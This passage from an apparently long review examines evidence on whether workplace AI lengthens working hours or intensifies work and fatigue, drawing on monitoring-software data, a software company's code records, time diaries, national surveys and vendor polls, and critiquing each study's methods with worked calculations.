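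Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* hours in the working week, researchers need about 2(1.96 + 0.84)²*s*²/*d*² people in each group, where *s* is the standard deviation of weekly hours. If *s* is eight hours, detecting a one-hour difference takes about 1,000 people per group.

Teammates tend to keep similar hours, so ten people on one team provide less information than ten unconnected people. Researchers allow for this by multiplying the required number of people by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the team size and *r* is the correlation between teammates' hours. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, and the experiment needs about 380 teams. Good records of each person's earlier hours might halve that to 190. These inputs are only plausible guesses, but they show that a company of 200 people is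 far too small. The 66 firms in the Copilot experiment could have reached the smaller figure with three teams each.

Finding teams that would go without AI for a year would probably be harder. METR has considered having each programmer use AI for all of their tasks or none. This would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but it might deter even more of them from joining. Assigning AI by team would have the same drawback. Employees without an official tool might also use a chatbot on their phones, as some people in the Copilot experiment's comparison group may have done.

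A more practical version would give every team a basic chatbot and half of them AI agents as well. This would measure only the additional effect of agents, not the effect of AI as a whole. But it would cover the background work and constant checking that seemed to strain people most in Ye's account, and more teams would probably agree to take part.

Employees would know which tools they had, and those who had read that AI intensifies work might report more strain for that reason. Changes that also appear in the logs would be more reliable evidence. If the teams with agents took on a wider range of tasks but worked the same hours, kept their breaks and felt no more tired after a year, Ye would be right that jobs expand but wrong to expect harm.

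## What computer activity logs show about the working day

Few experiments have followed people through a whole working day, but many employers use software that logs what staff do on their computers all day. These logs don't depend on memory and can cover thousands of people for years. ActivTrak, which sells such software, published two of the largest studies of AI and working time. Its *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026) appeared on a website that also advertises tools for monitoring employees, planning headcount and measuring the impact of AI. The company argues that most employers can't yet tell how AI is changing work, and it has a financial interest in convincing them of this.

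### What the software records and misses

ActivTrak (2026) explains in its annual workplace report how it turns records of the programs and websites people use into measures of their work. Productive time is spent in programs and sites that count as productive. Focus time is spent on a single task without interruptions or switching attention. Collaboration time is spent in meeting software, chat and messaging.

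These records omit much of the working day. Employees look idle when they read a contract on paper, and may look productive when they daydream in front of a spreadsheet. One habit Ye described is prompting AI during breaks, and software on a work computer would miss any of those prompts typed into a private phone.

Both of ActivTrak's studies report workday spans, which run from the first recorded activity to the last, so a tiny task late in the day can lengthen them a lot. Suppose someone works from nine to five, and one evening a week she also spends two minutes on a prompt at half past eight. Her span that day grows from 8 hours to just over 11.5, which raises her average for the five-day week by about 42 minutes, though she has worked only two minutes more. The prompt may still spoil her evening if she keeps thinking about it.

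Longer spans don't always mean more work in ActivTrak's data either. Among the groups compared by work location, employees who split a day between home and the office had the longest spans, at 9 hours 45 minutes, but the least productive time.

### Before and after people adopted AI

For its March 2026 study, ActivTrak compared the activity of 10,584 people at 376 companies in the 180 days before and after they adopted AI. It reported increases of 27 to 346 percent in every category of work it measured. Time in email rose by 104 percent, in chat and messaging by 145 percent, and in business management software by 94 percent. ActivTrak also found that AI users' daily focus time fell by 9 percent, or 23 minutes, while non-users' hardly changed.

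Focus time can fall while time in every software category rises, because it depends on how long people stay with one task, not which software they use. Someone who starts checking messages every ten minutes while writing a report loses focus time, even if she spends longer on the report than before.

The same publication contains much less alarming results for a wider group of 163,638 employees at 1,111 companies. Between 2023 and 2025, their average workday span shrank by 2 percent, to 8 hours 44 minutes, although productive time rose. The share of employees at risk of burnout, by ActivTrak's measure, fell by 22 percent, to 5 percent. *AI promised supreme productivity, but it's actually straining workloads for employees* (Burleigh, 2026) reported the increases in email and chat but not the declines in workday span and burnout risk.

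ActivTrak's burnout measure, however, is based on productive hours rather than exhaustion. Each employer sets a daily goal for productive hours, and the software counts people as "overutilized" when they exceed it by a certain margin. It classes those who spend more than 75 percent of their time in that state over a year as at risk of burnout. An employee worn out by six hours of constant switching would not count. If a manager responds to AI by raising the goal, fewer people will exceed it and the measured risk will fall, even if everyone is working harder. Ye's account predicts that managers will do this, so the measure could improve in the companies she worries about.

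ActivTrak also found that 23 percent of employees spent most of the year well below their goal, up from 19 percent. This is hard to reconcile with a general rise in workload. Either many people had less to do, or they did more of their work where the software couldn't record it.

Average productive time on Saturdays rose from 3 hours 10 minutes to 4 hours 37 minutes per worker. These averages presumably include only people who worked on a Saturday, since whole companies are unlikely to work half the day. In that case, the average would rise if people who used to check their email for ten minutes on Saturdays stopped doing it. ActivTrak's figures don't include the share of employees who worked at weekends, which would show whether weekend work had become more common.

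### How time could rise in every category

Some of the extra time in email and chat could have come from breaks. The average workday span was about two hours longer than the productive time within it, so people could have done more work without finishing later. Some could also have come from activities that the software doesn't record, for example if people sent messages instead of phoning.

People may also have had more messages to deal with. If AI halved the time each email took but people handled four times as many, their total time in email would double. Burleigh wrote that there was no category in which AI saved users time, but the totals can't show that, because they are also consistent with AI saving time on every email.

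Still, the increases are suspiciously large for the amount of AI that people used. Across ActivTrak's data, AI tools took up an average of 0.8 percent of working hours in 2025, or about four minutes in an eight-hour day. The software may have missed AI features inside other programs, and the 10,584 adopters may have used AI more than average. But it seems unlikely that a few minutes a day with a chatbot doubled the time people spent on email.

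The figures are also hard to reconcile. ActivTrak lists a 5 percent increase in collaboration for the same adopters, but says every category rose by at least 27 percent. Collaboration includes chat, which ActivTrak says rose by 145 percent. If no other part of collaboration fell, chat was initially at most 3.4 percent of it (5 divided by 145). That would be less than two minutes a day, even using the 2025 average of 52 minutes of collaboration. Either people hardly used chat before they adopted AI, or ActivTrak calculated the two increases in different ways.

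Averaging people's percentage changes could explain this. Suppose one employee goes from 1 minute of chat a day to 4, a rise of 300 percent, and another goes from 60 minutes to 54, a fall of 10 percent. The average change is a rise of 145 percent, but the two employees' combined chat time falls by three minutes a day. ActivTrak has not said whether it averaged people's percentage changes or compared total time.

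Missing records could also make recorded time rise in every program. If the software had logged a new employee for only 90 of the 180 days before she adopted AI, her total time in every program would appear to double without any change in her habits. ActivTrak could have avoided this problem by using daily averages or including only people with complete records, but its short description of the method doesn't make clear whether it did.

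The study also has no published comparison with people who did not adopt AI, except for focus time. Online collaboration overall grew 34 percent over two years, which is too slow to explain much of the increase. But some people probably began using AI when they took on a new job or a busy project, which would have brought more email anyway. The Copilot experiment avoided this problem by using a lottery, and its regular users spent less time on email. Other tools might have different effects.

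### The 90-minute gap

ActivTrak's second study compared AI users with non-users instead of following people as they adopted AI. It covered 9,140 knowledge workers at 467 companies from 1 April to 25 September 2026. Tech Times UK reported that the average workday spanned 8.4 to 9.1 hours for AI users and 7.6 hours for non-users. The gap was therefore 48 to 90 minutes, and ActivTrak used the larger figure in its headline.

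The range arises because ActivTrak divided AI users into groups. According to *AI use lengthens workdays by up to 90 minutes, study* (Sugue, 2026), light users spent less than 10 minutes a day on AI, regular users between 10 and 45 minutes, and heavy users more than 45 minutes in at least five sessions. Neither Sugue nor Tech Times UK gave a separate figure for each group, so their reports don't show whether the heavy users had the 9.1-hour spans. Wilkins attributed the whole range to heavy users.

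Other details suggest that heavy users were at the bottom of the range. They did 18 minutes more after-hours work a day than non-users, but it made up almost the same share of their day, at 32.3 percent compared with 31.9. If these are shares of the workday span, non-users did about 2.42 hours of after-hours work (31.9 percent of 7.6 hours). Heavy users would have done about 2.72 hours, which at 32.3 percent makes their span about 8.4 hours. The longest spans would then belong to light or regular users.

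This estimate implies that non-users worked nearly two and a half hours a day outside their schedules, which seems like a lot for people with a span of 7.6 hours. Perhaps many of the schedules in the software were out of date, or the percentages were shares of something other than the span. But if the estimate is right, the people who used AI for an hour a day had shorter spans than some who used it much less, which would be surprising if AI itself were lengthening the day.

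Gabriela Mauch, who leads ActivTrak's research, said that AI "contributes to longer workdays". The comparison can't establish this because people who already worked long hours may be more likely to adopt AI, as Gil noted in *AI Users Are Working Up to 90 Minutes Longer Every Day* (2026).

Part-time work alone could produce much of the gap. For example, if a fifth of non-users had six-hour spans and the rest had eight-hour spans, their average would be 7.6 hours. The way ActivTrak defined the groups could also contribute, because someone at a computer for nine hours has more chances to open a chatbot than someone at one for six.

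The gap was also much smaller in earlier data. ActivTrak (2025) reported that AI users' workdays were only eight minutes longer than non-users', at a time when 58 percent of employees used AI. By the end of 2025, 80 percent did. Working with AI may have become more demanding between the two studies, especially as agents spread. But the remaining non-users may also have become a more unusual group, with more part-timers or people who do little work on a computer. The 2026 study also covered far fewer companies than ActivTrak's annual reports, so the two gaps may not be comparable.

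ActivTrak's figures on divided attention have similar problems. Heavy users switched between programs 1.1 times an hour, compared with 0.95 for non-users, and averaged 37.8 minutes of uninterrupted work at a time, compared with 48.2 for light users. Both differences fit Ye's description of juggling. But Sugue reports that people whose AI was built into their main program switched 0.6 times an hour, while those who used it in a browser switched 1.7 to 4.2 times. Software engineers mostly had built-in tools, so an engineer supervising four agents inside one program might appear to be concentrating on one thing. The uninterrupted periods are also about three times as long as the 13-minute average in ActivTrak's March report, so the company must have measured focus differently in the two studies.

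### A company that wanted twice the output

Comparing each worker with their own past avoids many of these problems, provided there is also a comparison group. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for checking, and merging it adds those changes to the product.

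He and his colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. They compared each developer's activity before and after adopting AI, and subtracted the change among other developers whose use of AI had stayed the same. The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

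To see whether people had simply worked longer, the researchers looked at when developers submitted code and reviewed one another's work. The first two columns are averages for all developers. The others are estimates of how much an individual's habits changed on adopting AI, first without and then with an adjustment for anything that affected the whole company in a given month.

| Measure | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Change on adopting AI | Change after allowing for month |
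|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily span, in hours | 4.7 | 5.6 | +0.63 | +0.34 |
| Share of activity in off-hours | 7% | 11% | +2 points | +2 points |
| Active weekend days per month | 0.29 | 0.59 | +60% | +31% |
| Pull requests per active day | 1.4 | 2.5 | +26% | +8% |

Adopting AI was associated with a daily span about 40 minutes longer, or 20 minutes longer after adjusting for the month. The difference between the two estimates may reflect pressure on everyone to meet the target. These spans are shorter than ActivTrak's because they run from the first recorded coding activity to the last, which leaves out meetings and design work at the start or end of the day.

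He and colleagues warn that their measures overstate any increase in working hours, because every additional piece of code or review leaves another timestamp. For example, if a developer works for *L* hours and leaves *n* timestamps at random moments, the first and last will be *L*(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) hours apart on average. In an eight-hour day, the average span is 4.8 hours with four timestamps and 5.7 with six. The two extra timestamps lengthen the span by almost an hour, about as much as it grew at this company, even though the developer works the same hours.

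The rise in off-hours activity is harder to explain this way. The researchers counted activity as off-hours if it was more than five hours from a developer's usual time of day in 2024. If someone did twice as much at every hour, the number of off-hours timestamps would double but their share would stay the same. Agents submitting code overnight can't explain the rise either, because the results were similar when the researchers counted only pull requests and reviews, which agents at this company did not write. Work seems to have shifted somewhat towards evenings and weekends, as Ye reported, but only about half of the increase from 7 to 11 percent coincided with individual developers' adoption of AI.

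Most of the extra output came from developers producing more on each active day. They were also active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the increase. This supports the Berkeley claim of a faster pace, although developers with a better tool can produce more without more effort. Managers' pull requests rose the most, by an estimated 86 percent when they adopted AI. Many had probably written little code before, so this looks like the task expansion that Ye saw among product managers.

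The developers still chose when to adopt AI, and some may have started just as they took on a demanding project. The company was also unusual in having unlimited access to AI tools and a public target, which the company in the Berkeley study is not known to have had.

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company increasingly relied on AI to check code. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent.

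The human reviews also became less thorough. A typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written still took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to a decision than similar ones by the same developers.

Reviewers at this company seem to have coped with much of the extra load by checking less of it closely, whereas the engineers Ye described spent more time on corrections. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, so there was no sudden drop in quality. But that measure would miss faults nobody had noticed yet, and code that works now but will be hard to maintain.

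## What national surveys and time diaries show about hours

Activity logs cover only companies that choose to monitor their staff. National surveys and time diaries can cover whole workforces, but the two most detailed ones on AI and working time seem to contradict each other. In American diaries, people in the occupations that AI could affect most worked longer hours after ChatGPT appeared. In a Korean survey, people who used generative AI said it had reduced their working time. The findings differ partly because Jiang and colleagues compared occupations in the American diaries without knowing who used AI, while Suh and Oh asked Korean users how they thought AI had affected their own work.

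### What AI exposure measures

Researchers usually estimate an occupation's AI exposure by having people or a language model rate how much AI could affect each task on a standard list for that occupation. If the list for accountants has 20 tasks and the raters decide that ChatGPT could help with 12, every accountant gets a score of 60 percent, whether or not they use AI.

Jiang and colleagues used two such measures. For the period around ChatGPT's release, they used ratings from other economists, who had a language model judge whether ChatGPT could help people do each task more effectively. For their longer analysis, from 2004 to 2023, they built a measure from about 9,000 of the most cited AI patents. They had one of OpenAI's models rate, from 1 to 10, how closely each patent matched each occupation's tasks. Management analysts ranked near the top, and dancers, barbers and meat packers near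 the bottom.

The patents cover much more than generative AI. Influential ones include Apple's multi-touch gestures and a doorbell communication system. A rise in an occupation's exposure on this measure may therefore partly reflect the spread of smartphones and other software.

del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, criticise exposure scores for considering only whether AI could do a task, and ignoring the costs, laws and social factors that determine whether people adopt it. Bick and colleagues compared several scores with actual use in the United States and found that they predicted between 5 and 53 percent of the variation across occupations. Clerical workers used AI less than their scores suggested, perhaps because of privacy rules. People in jobs with a lot of autonomy often used it more, which sounds like the employees Ye observed.

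### Longer days in the American diaries

Each participant in the American Time Use Survey is interviewed once and describes the whole previous day in 15-minute intervals. Jiang and colleagues multiplied each person's working time by seven to get a weekly figure. They counted work done at home, but not commuting, second jobs or socialising at work. The diary has an advantage over most surveys about AI because people's opinions of AI are unlikely to affect how they describe their day. However, it doesn't record activities as short as a thirty-second prompt at lunch.

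The full dataset covers 124,385 people aged 16 to 65, but the best-known result comes from the 8,148 who kept diaries in 2022 or 2023. Jiang and colleagues ranked occupations by exposure on a scale from 1 to 100 and examined how hours changed between the two years. Each additional point of exposure was associated with an extra 0.075 hours of work a week in 2023. The lower and upper quartiles of exposure are 50 points apart, which corresponds to 3.75 hours a week. Leisure fell by about the same amount. The calculation adjusts for characteristics such as age and education, and for changes that affected a whole state or industry.

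This figure is a difference between two changes. For example, if average hours fell from 35 to 33 in a less exposed occupation and rose from 36 to 37.75 in a more exposed one, the figure would be 3.75 hours, even though people in the more exposed occupation worked only 1.75 hours more than before. The figure also averages over everyone in an occupation, including people who didn't use AI.

The longer analysis gave smaller results. Over the two decades, people in occupations at the upper quartile of exposure worked 2.25 hours a week more than those at the lower quartile. The difference fell to 1.15 hours when Jiang and colleagues compared each occupation with itself as its exposure changed. The smaller figure is more convincing, since management analysts and barbers differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI. Nearly all the leisure people lost was time away from screens, spent relaxing,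 travelling or sleeping. Time spent on television and games hardly changed.

The link between longer hours and AI that complements people's work disappeared where employers had many unfilled jobs relative to their workforce. Monitoring also seems to have mattered. In occupations that people can do from home, greater exposure to AI surveillance was associated with 2.2 more hours of work a week from 2020 onwards. This association did not appear among the self-employed, who have no employer to watch them. Jiang and colleagues interpret both results with a principal-agent model, which describes how an employer motivates a worker whose effort it can't fully observe.

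### Why 3.75 hours may be too high

The estimate seems too high given how few people used generative AI in 2023. In *From Exposure to Adoption*, Henseke (2026) found that nearly a quarter of European workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations used it in 2024, compared with 1.5 percent in the least exposed fifth. If the gap in the United States was also about 23 percentage points a year earlier, each additional user would have had to work 16 more hours a week to raise the average by 3.75 hours. Americans have adopted AI faster than Europeans, but even a 35-point gap would require nearly 11 extra hours a week per user.

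Some of the increase could have come from people who did not use AI themselves, like the engineers in the Berkeley study who reviewed their colleagues' AI-assisted code. But such people seem unlikely to account for most of it so soon after ChatGPT's release.

The estimate could be too large by chance. Each participant described a single day, which is a poor guide to their usual week, and more than a quarter did no work that day. The published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.9 to 6.6 hours. An effect near the bottom of that range would fit the number of people using AI much better.

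Results for smaller groups are even less certain. Jiang and colleagues found longer hours only in occupations where people had been working less than 45 hours a week, and suggested that AI mainly affects workers with more manageable schedules. But their sample included just 925 people from occupations with longer hours. The confidence interval for that group runs from about 19 fewer hours a week to 15 more, so the data can't show whether AI affected them differently.

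The comparison also includes only one full year before ChatGPT's release and one after it. If hours in office jobs were already rising faster than in manual jobs, that trend would look like an effect of ChatGPT. Employers were also changing their remote work rules around that time, which would have affected many of the same occupations. Running the same calculation on 2018 and 2019 would show how large a difference can arise without ChatGPT.

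The sample also includes unemployed people who could name a recent occupation, so average hours can rise because people find work. If two in every hundred people in an occupation moved from unemployment into a 40-hour job, the average would rise by 0.8 hours even if nobody already in work worked longer. Jiang and colleagues got similar results when they excluded unemployed people, but they describe that check for the twenty-year analysis, not for the ChatGPT comparison.

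Finally, they left out technology companies because they wanted to study industries that use AI rather than invent it. That made sense for their purposes, but it probably excludes people like the employees Ye interviewed, and it removes many of the earliest users of generative AI. The diaries therefore can't confirm what she saw, though they can show whether something similar happened in other industries.

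### What Korean workers said about their time

Suh and Oh, economists at South Korea's central bank, conducted their online survey in May and June 2025. They weighted the answers to match the country's workforce by occupation, age and gender. About 52 percent of workers had used generative AI for their job at some point, and 37 percent had done so in the previous week.

The survey first asked people how long they spent at work each week and how much of that time they worked, excluding breaks and idle time. People then chose their main tasks from a list for their occupation and estimated how AI had changed the time each task took, for example by half an hour a day. They also estimated how much of each task they now completed, counting their output before AI as 100.

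People who had used AI in the previous week reported that it reduced their working time by 3.8 percent on average, or 1.4 percent when averaged across all workers. About half reported little or no change, while a few reported saving more than 20 percent. Most of a typical user's savings came from a single task. Less experienced workers tended to save more.

Suh and Oh think people worked less intensely, partly because the time people saved had almost no correlation with the change in their output (0.008, where 1 would be a perfect match). On-the-job leisure also rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of users' time at work.

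The low correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Suppose two analysts each used to write ten reports in 40 hours, and AI makes both of them a tenth faster. One still writes ten reports, finishes in 36 hours, and reports a time saving but no extra output. The other writes eleven in about the same time as before and reports only the extra output. Across many such people, the correlation between time savings and extra output would be negative, even though all of them had benefited from AI. The survey could therefore produce a correlation near zero even if many workers had turned their greater speed into more work.

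Errors in people's answers would also weaken any correlation. Few people know how long a task took before they used AI, and METR's first experiment showed that even experienced programmers can believe AI has sped them up when it has slowed them down. The question about output was probably even harder to answer. About 36 percent of users said their output had fallen, which is surprising because the average user saved time. Some were still learning to use AI, but others may have misunderstood the question and given a lower number to mean the task now took less time.

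The survey provides better evidence about what workers valued. Users who saved more time reported a greater improvement in job satisfaction, even after Suh and Oh accounted for changes in output. On a scale from −5 to 5, saving an extra 10 percent of working time was associated with a rise of about 0.4 points, and producing 10 percent more with a rise of less than 0.1. Many employees in the Berkeley study enjoyed producing more, at least for a while, but their work may have been more interesting than that of the survey respondents.

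### The two results in a 40-hour week

The table applies the American and Korean percentage changes to a 40-hour week to make them easier to compare. Americans in the diary study worked an average of 35.2 hours a week, counting days off and people without jobs, so 3.75 hours is an increase of 10.7 percent.

| Result | What it measures | Change in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| American diaries, 2022 to 2023 | Work in more exposed occupations, relative to less exposed ones | 4.3 hours more (range 1.0 to 7.5) |
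| American diaries, 2004 to 2023 | Work within an occupation as its exposure rose from the lower to the upper quartile | 1.3 hours more (range 0.3 to 2.3) |
| Korean survey, recent AI users | Working time that people thought AI had saved | 1.5 hours less |
| Korean survey, all workers | The same savings, averaged over users and non-users | 0.6 hours less |

The first and third rows differ by nearly six hours. But the first would include any new tasks people took on because of AI, while the third depends mainly on what happened to their existing tasks.

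The Korean savings are also larger than the increase in on-the-job leisure. In a 40-hour week, an increase of 1.3 percentage points is 31 minutes, or about a third of the 1.5 hours saved. The other hour must have gone elsewhere, perhaps to leaving work earlier or to tasks that people had not listed. Suh and Oh's claim that the saved time went "mainly" to on-the-job leisure therefore seems too strong.

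### New tasks in Denmark and the rest of Europe

Danish workers reported time savings similar to those in Korea but described using the saved time differently. According to TechRadar's *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time*, which covered the 2025 version of the Danish study, chatbots saved users 2.8 percent of their time, or about 1.1 hours in a 40-hour week. Users spent most of the saved time on other work. Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out an average change in recorded hours of more than about 48 minutes in a 40-hour week.

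The Danish result rules out anything close to the American estimate, at least for officially recorded hours. Those records probably miss a lot of unpaid evening work, which a time diary would include. If Danish employees had started using a chatbot to answer emails after dinner, their recorded hours might not have changed.

Some Danish users reported new tasks, but the survey doesn't show whether their workloads grew, because they may have dropped other tasks to make room. TechRadar nevertheless described the new tasks as "adding to their workloads". New tasks were about twice as common where employers promoted AI, which suggests that managers influence whether people take on new tasks even when they don't assign specific ones. But employers who promote AI may also be more likely to reorganise work for other reasons.

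Henseke tried to separate the effect of AI from changes that would have happened anyway, using face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. The interviewers asked workers whether technology had removed some of their tasks and whether it had created new ones. AI users were 13 percentage points more likely than similar non-users to say technology had removed tasks, and 10 points more likely to say it had created new ones.

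Those gaps could exist because people in fast-changing jobs are quicker to try AI. To address this selection problem, Henseke grouped computer users by country and broad occupation. He then used a shift-share design, predicting each group's AI use from the occupation's exposure and how common AI was in the country. If AI changes people's tasks, the largest changes should appear in highly exposed occupations in countries with widespread AI use, beyond what is usual for the occupation or the country. Henseke found no detectable effect on either question.

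For new tasks, however, this result is inconclusive. The best estimate was that using AI made people 10 percentage points more likely to report new tasks, the same as the original gap between users and non-users, but the confidence interval ran from about −22 to +42 points, too wide to distinguish the effect from zero. The result for removed tasks is more informative, because it makes the original 13-point gap unlikely to be an effect of AI.

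Only 12 percent of the European workers used AI at the time, and most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024, before agents were common. The questions were about technology in general and didn't cover how much time the new tasks took. The study is therefore a better guide to how slowly jobs changed in the first 18 months after ChatGPT than to whether AI intensifies work.

### A few workers save most of the time

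An American survey from the summer of 2026 shows why averages can be misleading. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) questioned 20,275 workers for *AI and Time at Work*, a Northeastern University report, as part of a larger survey of adults. About 45 percent used AI for work at least once a month, and 33 percent also said it saved them at least an hour a week. Only 9 percent said it saved them eight hours or more, but they accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

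These figures imply that workers, including those who don't use AI, saved an average of at least 58 minutes a week, since the 9 percent saved at least eight hours each and the other 24 percent at least one. That is more than the 34 minutes in Korea, but the American survey took place a year later, when the tools had improved. Its participants came from online panels that people choose to join, and may be more comfortable with technology than the average worker.

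Time savings varied widely by industry. In information and technology, 74 percent of workers saved at least an hour a week, compared with 20 percent in hospitality and services. The company in the Berkeley study is therefore in the industry where workers have the most saved time to fill.

A large change among a few people can almost disappear in a national average. Suppose the 9 percent who save the most time take on so many new tasks that they work four hours a week longer, and nobody else's hours change. Average hours would rise by only 22 minutes a week, which most national studies would have trouble detecting.

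Lazer and colleagues also asked whether employers had expected more work from people since AI became available. Of respondents who said almost everyone at their workplace used AI, 66 percent said yes, compared with 25 percent of those who said only a few people did. This is the most direct national evidence for Ye's account of expectations rising as people see what their colleagues can do. It may also help explain why the Copilot experiment found so little new work, since most participants had few colleagues with the tool.

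Demanding employers may be more likely to push everyone to use AI, though, in which case expectations might have risen without it. Workers could also be wrong about what their managers expect. Surveying the same people again after AI had spread through their workplace would help show whether AI use or higher expectations came first.

### Polls sponsored by software companies

Two polls published in late 2026 suggest that many people are saving time. Both sponsors sell office software and benefit if customers believe that AI saves time.

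In April, the research company Nielsen surveyed 1,701 directors and senior managers in seven countries for monday.com, which makes project management software. Business Quarter's *AI reshapes management workloads and employee assessments* (2026) reports that 43 percent of those in Britain said AI had shortened their working day, compared with 40 percent in the United States and 29 percent in France. Business Quarter points out that nobody recorded their hours independently.

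In the same poll, 44 percent of the British managers spent more time and effort reviewing and guiding their team's output, according to Ingham (2026) in *AI has cut daily working time, say 43 per cent of UK bosses*. Some 55 percent said that finding and testing good uses for AI took more effort than it saved. A manager could give all three answers if, for example, AI wrote her status updates but her staff sent her more to read. The poll covered only managers, so it can't show whether the people they manage also had shorter days.

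The other sponsor was Zoom, the video-meeting company, which worked with the polling firm Morning Consult to survey over 1,000 office workers and other knowledge workers. Royle reports in the Fortune article *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks* that 76 percent of those who used AI said it saved them at least 30 minutes a day. That would be at least 2.5 hours a week, well above the Korean average.

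Royle wrote that workers were using the time for "a real break, not more work". This claim rests mainly on a stated preference, since 80 percent of AI users said they would use time gained from AI for a proper break. A more relevant result is that 70 percent said AI was helping them step away from their screens. But three-quarters of respondents still ate lunch at their desks, so many had not yet regained a proper break.

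### How the findings could fit together

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies measure different things. Dana, the invented product manager, saved eight hours a week on writing, but her week still grew by seven hours. In a survey about time saved on existing tasks, she could truthfully report a large saving. A time diary would show her working more. Danish records might show no change, because her employer still paid her for 40 hours.

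In the Korean survey, people who worked longer hours were more likely to use AI, yet users said that AI had reduced their working time. A researcher might therefore conclude that AI lengthens or shortens the work week, depending on whether they only compared users' hours with non-users' hours or only asked users about time savings.

Differences in dates are less likely to explain the results. The largest increase in hours comes from 2023, when the tools were weakest and the fewest people used them, while the Korean savings come from 2025. If better tools and wider use caused longer hours, the results should be reversed. People may have put in extra hours to learn the new tools in 2023 and benefited later, but the diaries don't show what they did at work.

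Differences between jobs and countries could matter more. Suh and Oh suggest that many Korean employees have fixed output targets, so those who finish early can rest. Employees at the company Ye studied seem to have had more freedom to add tasks. The American diaries give similar evidence, since AI exposure did not come with longer hours where employers were short of staff and workers could presumably push back more easily. But no one has surveyed all of these countries with the same questions, so it is hard to separate differences between their workforces from differences between the surveys.

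Survey wording may also explain part of the contrast between Denmark and Korea. Danish workers said what they did with the time they saved, and some may have answered "other tasks" rather than admit to longer breaks. Korean workers reported their total and active time separately, which makes idle time easier to admit. The Danish study also covered 11 occupations that AI could affect strongly, whereas the Korean one covered everyone from farm workers to managers.

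A time diary that also recorded whether people used AI that day would avoid several of these problems. Until one exists, researchers could repeat the American analysis with diaries from 2024 onwards. AI use has grown much since 2023, so if it caused the longer hours, the gap between more and less exposed occupations should have kept growing. If the gap has shrunk, the 3.75 hours were probably due to chance or to something else that happened in 2023.

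## What surveys show about fatigue and burnout

Researchers who study strain usually have to ask workers how tired they are, because they can't tell from the hours worked. Ranganathan and Ye warned that intensified work could lead to both fatigue and burnout. The two feel different and last for different lengths of time, and researchers measure them with different questions.

### Lasting burnout and short-term fatigue

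Psychologists usually describe burnout as a lasting response to stress at work, with three parts: emotional exhaustion, cynicism about the job and a weaker sense of doing it well. Many measure it with the Maslach Burnout Inventory. *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout* (Wang and Li, 2026) used a version with 15 statements, such as "I feel emotionally drained from my work." *Social comparison contributes to work exhaustion* (Savolainen, Osma and colleagues, 2026) used only the five statements about exhaustion. Finnish workers rated how often each applied to them, from 0 (never) to 6 (daily), and their total scores averaged about 15 out of 30.

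Mental fatigue can come and go within a day, so researchers often ask about it right after a task. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), for example, participants rated how demanding the tasks were, how hard they had to work, how stressed they felt and how rushed the pace was. A programmer could give high ratings every afternoon without burning out if she recovered every night, while a dull job that requires little attention could still burn someone out. ActivTrak bases its measure of burnout risk on productive hours, which don't directly measure fatigue or burnout.

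### The "brain fry" survey

In March 2026, a month after the Berkeley article, the same magazine published a survey on mental fatigue by researchers from the University of California, Riverside and Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on AI. It covered 1,488 full-time American workers at large companies, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), a blogger on technology and work. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* reports that 14 percent of those who used AI had experienced what the researchers call brain fry, mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity".

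People described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, slow decisions and headaches. One finance director went back and forth with AI until "I couldn't even comprehend if what I had created even made sense", and had to leave the work until the next day.

The 14 percent comes from a single yes-or-no question about whether people had ever felt this way. Someone who had felt it for one afternoon could answer yes, so the figure doesn't show how many people felt it at the time of the survey. Respondents also had to judge for themselves whether AI had caused their fatigue. It would help to know how many would also attribute fatigue to meetings or spreadsheets.

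Overseeing AI was the most tiring way to use it. People whose AI tools needed a lot of oversight reported 14 percent more mental effort, 12 percent more fatigue and 19 percent more information overload, according to The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*. These percentages are hard to interpret. On a five-point scale, for instance, 14 percent could be the difference between 3.5 and 4.

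Self-reported productivity also varied with the number of tools people used. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, wrote that it "plummeted" when people used four or more, but the average ratings in Isarta's *Brain Fry* show a more modest drop. They were 3.3 out of 5 with one tool, 3.8 with two, 4.1 with three and 3.7 with four or more, so people with the most tools still rated themselves as more productive than people with one.

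Two results are relevant to Ye's account of rising expectations. Employees who thought their organisation would expect more work from them because of AI reported more fatigue, according to HCAMag's *Too much AI causing 'brain fry' among employees*. Those who felt their employer valued work-life balance reported 28 percent less fatigue, according to The Decoder. Both results are consistent with workplace norms affecting how tiring AI is, although exhausted people may also judge their employers more harshly.

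### Does brain fry make people quit?

People with brain fry reported 39 percent more major errors than other AI users, and 34 percent of them intended to leave their jobs, compared with 25 percent of the others. BCG wrote in its notice about the study, *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), that brain fry can increase errors and the intention to quit.

A one-time survey can't establish that fatigue makes people want to leave their jobs. People who already want to leave may find their work more tiring for that reason. Overwork could also cause both the fatigue and the wish to leave, as in this hypothetical company with 1,000 AI users.

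| | Overloaded jobs (500 people) | Other jobs (500 people) | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
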